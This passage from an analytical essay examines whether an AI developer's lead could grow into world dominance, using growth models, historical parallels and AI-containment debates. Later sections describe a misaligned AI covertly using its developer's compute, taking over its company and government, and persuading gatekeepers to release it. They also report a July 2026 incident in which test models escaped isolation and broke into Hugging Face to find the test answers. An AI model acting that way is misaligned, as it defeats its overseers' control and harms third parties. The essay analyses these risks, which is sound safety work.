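If a is negative, the follower catches up in technology by copying and learning. If a is positive, better AI speeds up further AI development, as in an intelligence explosion. The number b measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and c measures how much better technology increases that use. The number d is negative because markets fill up and followers adopt the technology too. The gaps in technology and use both shrink to zero only if a + d is negative and a·d is greater than b·c. Otherwise, even a small lead grows.

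The economies in the model can therefore either converge or diverge. In an example Sytsma calls a "scaling wall", a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. Here a·d is 0.0625 and b·c is 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another example, a and d are both −0.2, so technology still leaks to the follower quickly, but b and c are both 0.9. Their product is 0.81, compared with 0.04 for a·d, and the gaps grow even without self-improving AI. A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower either, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more.

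Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Its length had little effect on whether the gap grew at all, as the economies converged in only 20% to 24% of the runs for each head start. In about half of all runs, income per person in the leading economy reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made this more likely. With a three-month head start, it happened in 46% of the runs where investment responded quickly and 39% of those where it responded slowly. With a 24-month head start, the figures were 62% and 58%.

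These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. He drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about five runs in eight had self-improving AI built in. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82, or about 5%, reached a gap that large. The upper limit of 0.50 combines Forethought's estimates with Sytsma's own assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up never spreads to the follower. Anyone who thinks AI methods will keep leaking between developers should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes than in the headline figures.

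Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and its investment in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and use its AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, as a share of the runs that would otherwise have reached one.

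| Policy and strength | Self-improving AI | No self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The policies do so little against self-improving AI because they rarely remove the cause of the growth. Medium-strength denial lowers a by 0.04, and strong denial lowers it by 0.06. If a was 0.3, it is still well above zero, and the gap keeps widening, but a little more slowly. In runs with self-improving AI, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, but this share fell quickly as the follower waited.

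A policy that slows the growth of a lead causes a longer delay if it starts early, because the slower rate has more time to make a difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the logarithm of the income ratio grows by 30% a year and a policy cuts this to 24%. If the policy begins when the leader is twice as rich, the leader takes about 19 months longer to become a hundred times as rich. If it begins when the leader is five times as rich, the delay is only about 11 months.

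Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably and stays under human control, so his results apply only to a leader that never has to switch off its best AI. The timescale is also longer than in the opening case of a developer with a misbehaving AI. Even with self-improving AI, a hundredfold income gap took about ten years on average, while the gap in technical ability could become dangerous much sooner.

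### Whether research is already speeding up

The doubling time of AI time horizons has been getting shorter, which is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though other causes could produce the same trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 as of August. The recent figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast pace to a shift of compute into reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training already takes up a large share of the compute.

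METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR derived this estimate from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

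METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check the central judgement.

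Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in August the company publicly reported a speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures in the private version of that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which it sets at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

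METR's estimate changed some forecasts considerably. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's forecasts had hardly moved. By November 10, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term for AI so good at research that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep it. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

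Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They then tried several methods of extrapolation, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on their forecast and some of the methods build directly on its figures. One of the other methods relies on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too high. METR had already criticised a staff survey at Anthropic in May, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

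Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited an unusually good result from one of its models to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than the index, though it may reflect more recent work.

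A company can write code much faster without doing research much faster. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa considered a researcher who had spent half their time coding. If the researcher's other work is also necessary and can't go any faster, even instant coding can at most double their output. This could explain why progress stayed on trend while AI came to write most of the code at Google DeepMind. So a rise in the share of code written by AI is weak evidence about the size of a company's lead.

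If Anthropic had moved twice as fast as its rivals for a year, its lead should have grown by about twelve months. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after its release. Either OpenAI has sped up too, or the doubling is an overestimate, or Anthropic is holding back much better models. If several leading developers are speeding up together, the lead in months may not grow, but each month of it will represent more progress.

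### Whether a fast follower could use the leader's AI

A follower may be able to make progress using the leader's AI as well as its own. Suppose the leader builds one model, uses it to develop a better one, uses that to develop a third, and then sells access to the third. A follower could use the third model to develop a fourth without having paid for any of the earlier steps, and might even finish before the leader does. Self-improving AI would then help followers catch up, because the leader would be selling them a model that is good at AI research.

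The objection is strongest if a leader sells its best model as soon as it is ready and lets customers use it for AI research. Even then, a follower would lack the leader's internal data, its records of what had failed, and its compute for experiments and training. If Forethought's critics are right that experiments are the main limit on progress, access to a better model would not help a company with few chips very much.

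The leader can also keep its best model to itself. It could sell a weaker general model, or one that is very good in a narrow field but poor at AI research. It could also limit how much work customers can give the model. Its terms of service could forbid customers from using its models to develop competing AI, though such a ban would be hard to enforce. If running AI systems that do research takes a lot of compute, the leader may prefer to use that compute for its own research. Leading developers already protect some of what their models produce, for example by hiding the full reasoning behind an answer so that rivals can't train on it.

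Withholding a model makes the follower do its research with older AI. If the leader keeps each model for six months before selling it and ability doubles every 3.6 months, the follower's AI is about a third as able as the leader's. If ability doubles every 1.8 months, it is about a tenth as able. A fixed delay therefore protects the leader better when progress is faster. Faster progress also makes withholding more expensive, because the leader gives up the income from its most valuable product. Competition has so far tended to shorten such delays.

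Withholding the model protects the leader only from customers. A rival that has developed a similar model doesn't need access, and a thief can get around the restriction, so the leader also needs good security. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

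## Whether a lead of months or years is enough to dominate

A developer whose AI is several times as able as anyone else's still has to turn that ability into power, in the form of weapons, money or influence, before a follower catches up. People disagree about how long a lead it would need to gain enough power to dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

### Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the takeoff

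In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the first project's lead with the length of the "takeoff", the rise from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts, because two projects are unlikely to be within weeks of each other. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably take off at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of moderate length could have either result.

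The leader may win even when two takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, the leader has a six-month lead, and each AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. It then takes only three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

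With these figures, any lead longer than three months lets the leader finish before the follower reaches the crossover. With a one-month lead, the follower would be two months past the crossover when the leader finished, and the result would depend on how much the AI improves in the last month. The public leads between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were a few weeks at most, although the true leads may have been longer.

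To see what leads are plausible, Bostrom looked at six technologies for which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First country and year | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | 4 |
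| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 |

None of these leads produced world domination, so the table shows how long leads last but not how much power they give. All six technologies also needed a lot of physical construction, and Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a better comparison for AI. British government cryptographers knew two basic methods of modern encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. An idea can evidently stay secret for years, at least when nobody outside knows there is anything to look for.

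Bostrom also argues that a long lead can help a developer stay ahead. A follower that is too far behind may not be able to use the leader's latest methods even if it learns about them, much as a racing cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

### Whether a project could dominate if progress is gradual

Bostrom's case is strongest for a fast takeoff. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a fast takeoff. His post, which AI Impacts republished, starts from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

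Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of technology would take from three years down to about four months. A lead of that length might therefore be enough, and he put the chance that some project would be able to dominate at 30% or more. The historical comparison is rough, because a 1939 army in 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts. Kokotajlo also said he was no historian.

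Christiano doubts that a company could get far enough ahead to dominate. In a 2014 guest section of Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, he argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. If the group keeps the technology secret, it still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same output, so his estimate is less reassuring now than in 2014.

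Replying to Kokotajlo, Christiano added that companies let others pay to use their inventions because the money funds more inventions. A company that refused to sell would have less money for research and would fall behind, unless it could steal what others had discovered. He accepted that a major country could pull ahead of the others and win a war.

Kokotajlo argued that a project can stay ahead even if its rivals together invent far more. In his model, each project can use all public inventions as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret inventions has the most in total. He thought investors or a rich parent company could support such a project for about five years. Google's parent company was already supporting DeepMind, which was losing something like a billion dollars a year. Leaks would not necessarily end the lead, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the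 Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried to keep its early industrial technology secret and failed, but Kokotajlo expected one company to leak much less than a whole economy.

The leading developers now sell access to their models without giving away the weights or many of their methods. This weakens Christiano's point about money, although developers who are behind can still distill the models they pay for.

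Kokotajlo later withdrew his argument for a different reason. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader has 300 secret ideas and its nearest rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rival discovers 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

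Faster progress also shortens the lead needed for dominance, which Kokotajlo estimates would fall from 30 years to three. But the leader in the example is no closer to dominance, because it still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. To get closer, it has to build up secret ideas much faster than before, and it can't do that if most of its progress comes from public discoveries that help its rivals equally. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

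Kokotajlo still thought one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did a large enough share of the important research, and suggested that 30% would probably be enough. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's best public model in November 2026, which suggests that no single company was far ahead then, even if a few companies together do most of the research.

### Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War

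Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is much more confident. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

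Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would put the leader 20 or 30 years ahead in technology, as in the Gulf War, but a lead of one year would put it only ten years ahead. He also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader would have AI far beyond human level by the end of it and the follower would not.

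The Gulf War shows what better weapons can do in a battle. But the coalition had been making and using many of these weapons for years, and it spent about six months moving its forces into position before the ground attack. It was also trying to free Kuwait, not to rule Iraq, whose government survived. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues from the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq that even a far stronger country can fail to impose the government it wants. These failures are weaker evidence about an attacker that doesn't care how many people it kills, since the United States was trying to win within limits its own public would accept.

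### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test is the period when only the United States had atomic bombs, which it used to destroy two cities. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin dates this period from the first American test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. That 49-month lead was far longer than any measured lead between today's top AI developers.

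The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of the late 1940s. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the military balance in those years, gives the stockpile as 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400.

Using the bombs would also have been slow. From 1946 to mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the assembly teams together could prepare only two a day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target.

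The Soviet army had about 175 divisions. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in two to six months, and they expected American troops there to retreat at first. The United States would then bomb Soviet industry while raising an army for a long ground war. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* concludes that the bombing alone would not have defeated the Soviet Union.

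The monopoly still seems to have made Soviet leaders more cautious. They withdrew their troops from Iran in 1946 and gave up their request for an occupation zone in Japan. In June 1948, more than a year before they had a bomb, they did blockade the western part of Berlin, but they accepted defeat when the Americans got around the blockade. The chapter attributes this restraint partly to fear of a nuclear attack, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed that risk during the Berlin crisis.

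The lead therefore gave the United States some influence, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Some senior American officers favoured a preventive war. President Truman approved planning for the use of atomic weapons but said he prayed he would never have to order their use. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. By that test, the United States probably lacked the ability for most of its atomic monopoly, and Truman lacked the will throughout.

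American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress in 1945 that another country would need 5 to 20 years to build a bomb. In September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, nearly four years later than it did. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew that a trust he controlled held 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could build the necessary industry. Uranium and industry did turn out to be the main obstacles, but Groves had not expected Stalin to force the project through regardless of the harm to civilians. An AI developer could overestimate its own lead in the same way, by assuming that a rival will face the same difficulties it did and work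 no harder to overcome them.

The US nuclear monopoly shows that being first with a technology may bring little power until its owner has enough of it and can use it reliably. It is weaker evidence of how long AI would take to reach that stage. Each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium, whereas a developer can quickly copy a trained model onto all the suitable hardware it has. AI may also speed up its own development, which bombs did not do. The monopoly is also only one case, and the leader was a democracy that had just finished a world war.

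### From better AI to power over others

A new weapon designed by AI would have to go through the same stages as the atomic bomb. The leader would have to develop a working version, produce enough copies, and train people or machines to use them. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years to build the first bombs, and no country has done it faster since. Building a stockpile of 170 took about four more years. American bomber crews were still missing their targets three years after Hiroshima.

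The political scientist James Fearon expects these delays to remain even if AI produces excellent designs. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he considers an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. People would still have to set up factories and production processes, which involves many small decisions by people who want different things. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions before they could use the drones. Fearon gives no figure for the delay, but he suggests that the biggest military advantage may go to whoever uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient.

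Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up this stage, with robot factories multiplying quickly and economies growing by tens of percent a year. But at 30% growth a year, a six-month head start would make an economy about 14% larger than it would otherwise be, which is not enough to produce a much larger arsenal. A lead of several years would matter much more, especially if the leader's growth kept accelerating.

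Cyberattacks can avoid most of these delays. In Pimpale's comparison of possible weapons, nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Pimpale also asks how long an attacker would have to control the AI, which could range from a few hours to much longer. A leader could carry out a cyberattack during a lead too short for building factories. But Fearon thinks that disabling a nuclear power's command and communications would work only for a while, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

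Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to dominating another country. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To remove that danger, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of an opponent's weapons before launch or stop them from reaching their targets. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, huge numbers of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

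Fearon thinks such an attack is very unlikely to be reliable enough. It would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody could test it under real conditions first. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would have only a 37% chance of destroying all of them, if the chances are independent. The defender can lower the odds further by using decoys, moving weapons at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. It can also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, where missile defences could not stop them.

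These countermeasures take time, and a defender might not finish them if the leader's AI improved greatly within months. But the leader would also need time to build the sensors, drones and interceptors, and preparations on that scale would be hard to hide. Fearon's argument therefore seems convincing for a lead of a few months. It is less certain for a lead of several years, because the leader could build this equipment while its opponent still relied on older defences.

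A nuclear deterrent may fail to keep the peace even if it would survive an attack. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might try to stop that rival, including by sabotage.

### When the AI is the first mover

An AI that goes wrong inside the leading project starts with that project's lead. Kokotajlo worried mainly about this case. He thought people who had aligned a superior AI might choose not to take over the world, whereas a misaligned AI might do it.

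Such an AI would have some advantages over a human organisation. Bostrom points out that companies find it hard to keep secrets because their employees have their own interests and rivals can hire or bribe them, but the parts of an AI system might all work towards the same goal. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom also thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. An AI might not share Truman's reluctance to kill, and it has no population for an opponent to threaten with nuclear weapons, although it needs data centres and electricity.

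The AI might not need to build its own factories or armies if it could control people who already have them. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AIs first take over the company that built or bought them. The company then gains control of the US government without a war, through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dishonest methods.

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are a possible precedent, since a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. In the discussion under Grace's summary, other readers objected that the Spanish had help from European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have human allies too. For example, it might advise one side in a war between people and end up in charge afterward.

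Doubts about whether AI could make one country dominant are only partly reassuring because, as Mateusz notes, an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation even if no country could use it to impose its values on others in a morally acceptable way.

But a misaligned AI also has problems its developer doesn't. The developer can openly buy chips, hire people and sign contracts. The AI has no legal right to any of the developer's resources, so it has to use them without permission or get people to act for it. It also has to keep its plans secret. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, such as a known nuclear arsenal, from covert ones, which work only as long as others don't know about them. A government can threaten others with a public capability and may never have to use it. If an AI revealed a covert capability while still running on its developer's machines, the developer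 would have a reason to switch it off.

A misbehaving AI can use up much of its lead by working in secret. Suppose it can use 2% of the company's compute without anyone noticing, and that its progress is proportional to its compute. A task that would take a week with all the company's compute would then take the AI 50 weeks, which is longer than any measured lead between the top developers. A follower would probably have built a comparable AI by then.

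The AI would lose much less time if the company had already put it in charge of AI research. It could then influence the design of the next model as part of its normal work, without extra compute. The company would be using its lead to develop a more capable successor that might have the same fault, and rivals' progress would give the company a reason to hurry.

A misbehaving AI can use its developer's full lead only if nobody notices the problem and shuts it down first. How much it can achieve in the time it has depends heavily on which outside systems it can reach.

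## Whether a capable AI can be kept offline

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, in which an AI runs on computers with no connection to any outside system. The AI can then affect the world only through what its operators let out, such as text on a screen or a file carried to another machine. People debated whether an air gap could contain a superhuman AI long before any developer had a model worth isolating.

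### The case for isolation

Supporters of isolation point out that physical limits apply to any intelligence. A program can't send a message from hardware that has no means of transmission, and it can't run without electricity, which its operators control. Greater intelligence makes an AI better at finding escape routes that its builders overlooked, but it doesn't help if none exist.

Operators can also limit how much information the AI sends out. An AI that may only answer yes or no gives one bit per answer, so ten answers can convey at most 2^10, or 1,024, different messages. A page of English text carries about 2,000 bits, which allows 2^2000 messages. Ten yes-or-no answers leave the AI little room to arrange anything harmful, but they are also too few to convey the design of a new drug.

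In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a compromise, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. They considered precautions such as physically isolating the oracle and resetting it between questions so that it couldn't manipulate the same person over many conversations. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that acts freely, but could still be dangerous.

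One danger is that people act on the answers. If researchers ask an oracle for a cure and receive a recipe they don't fully understand, they can throw it away or follow it. If they follow it, the AI has acted on the world through them. Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he expected the fast-thinking prisoner in his example to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

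### Whether people can be trusted to keep it in

Yudkowsky tested the worry that an AI could talk its way out of confinement. In his AI-box experiments, which began in 2002, one person played the AI and another played a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They exchanged text messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep up the conversation but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The person playing the AI could not offer real-world rewards, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count. Both players agreed to reveal only the result.

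Yudkowsky played the AI in two games in 2002, and both gatekeepers let him out. In a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported playing three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games show that a person who intends to refuse may still give in. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because the players were few and chose to take part, and nobody else can examine the conversations. A superhuman AI might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but a developer can also make release harder than it was in the game, where one person could decide alone. If three gatekeepers had to agree and each independently had a 60% chance of giving in, the AI would get out about 22% of the time (0.6^3). Their decisions may not be independent, however, since a gatekeeper who has given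 in can help persuade the others.

### What the undecidability proof rules out

A program that checked the AI's behaviour in advance would remove the need to rely on gatekeepers. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no such program can work in every case. The argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will eventually finish.

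The argument assumes that a perfect test for harm exists and derives a contradiction. Call the test Harm(P, x). It always gives an answer, which is "yes" if running program P on input x would harm people and "no" if it wouldn't. Now take any harmless program T with an input i, and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run T on i.
2. If that run finishes, do something that harms people.

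Q harms people if T finishes and does nothing harmful if T runs forever, so applying the test to Q would reveal whether T finishes. Since this works for any T and i, the test would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the perfect test can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating the superintelligence, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice.

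The proof only rules out a test that is right about every program. A developer could still use a test that approves only programs it can prove safe. Such a test would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if its proofs were sound and its definition of harm was right. The proof applies to ordinary software as much as to AI, and similar reasoning rules out a perfect virus scanner.

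Operators can isolate a computer without predicting what its programs will do. If the computer has no connection to the outside, Q stays inside whether or not T finishes. The operators can also cut the power after an hour, regardless of whether the program would eventually have finished.

The proof matters more when the operators want to take something out of the room. If an isolated AI writes a large program that the company wants to use, someone has to decide whether the program is safe, and no automatic test will always get this right. Letting only a few short answers out of the room avoids most of this difficulty but gives up most of the benefit of having the AI.

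### Why developers connect their models

Today's developers mostly want to sell agents, which are very different from oracles. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and software. An agent that books travel or repairs a customer's website has to connect to the systems involved, and customers have to connect to the agent.

Developers also connect models to the internet during training and testing. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, some of its research tasks were meant to run without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or had to install software. The company set its controls to balance security against usefulness, based on how dangerous it thought its models were at the time. Internet access also makes testing more realistic. AISI, for example, used to provide it by default in its cybersecurity tests.

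Disconnecting everything slows research. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still pausing some work in late August and had delayed its next model, Astra. Anthropic also paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

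### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment failed to isolate two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world case of loss of control.

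The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report, and counts days from the models' arrival on the internet.

| Date | Event | Days since the models got online |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | The models reach the internet from their test environment | 0 |
| July 11 | They first get into Hugging Face's internal systems | 3 |
| July 13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends | 5 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public | 8 |
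| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer | 9 |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 11 |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own models | 12 |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public | 13 |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about two and a half days after it began, without knowing whose AI was responsible. It announced the attack three days later. OpenAI identified its models as the source four days after the announcement, which was nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's systems.

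Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the models took between the early morning of July 9 and the afternoon of July 13, according to the extracts that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is about 160 actions an hour. Most of them failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but an attacker that can keep trying at this rate doesn't need most of its attempts to succeed.

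#### Where the accounts differ

It isn't entirely clear when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, puts the detection "earlier this week", which suggests about July 13. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday, July 11.

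Both dates may be right, since Hugging Face's automatic systems could have detected the attack on Saturday and its staff could have noticed it on Monday. According to Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, the systems detected the attack but didn't mark the alert as urgent, so it never reached the staff on call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. It analysed the attack with an open-weight model from Z.ai, a competitor of OpenAI.

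The accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI said its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters report, writes that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, when staff found evidence in internal logs on the weekend of July 18 and 19. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

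The two versions can be reconciled. OpenAI's monitoring did raise the alert on July 19, but at that point the company saw only a problem inside its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them after its own investigation, which was how the companies realised they were dealing with the same incident, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

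Willison's timeline, taken from an OpenAI talk, dates the first contact to July 16, while the technical report dates it to July 17. Paganini writes that the companies first discussed the intrusion around July 20, which is consistent with the earlier dates if the first message was only a customer's question about whether its data was safe. On both July 16 and July 17, the tests were still running, so the company whose models had carried out the attack was asking the victim about it before the tests had ended.

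#### What took so long

According to OpenAI's report, the models reached the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, and the alert came eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 on July 19. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 that afternoon. Noticing the problem took about 98% of the total time, and deciding what to do and starting to do it took the other five and a half hours.

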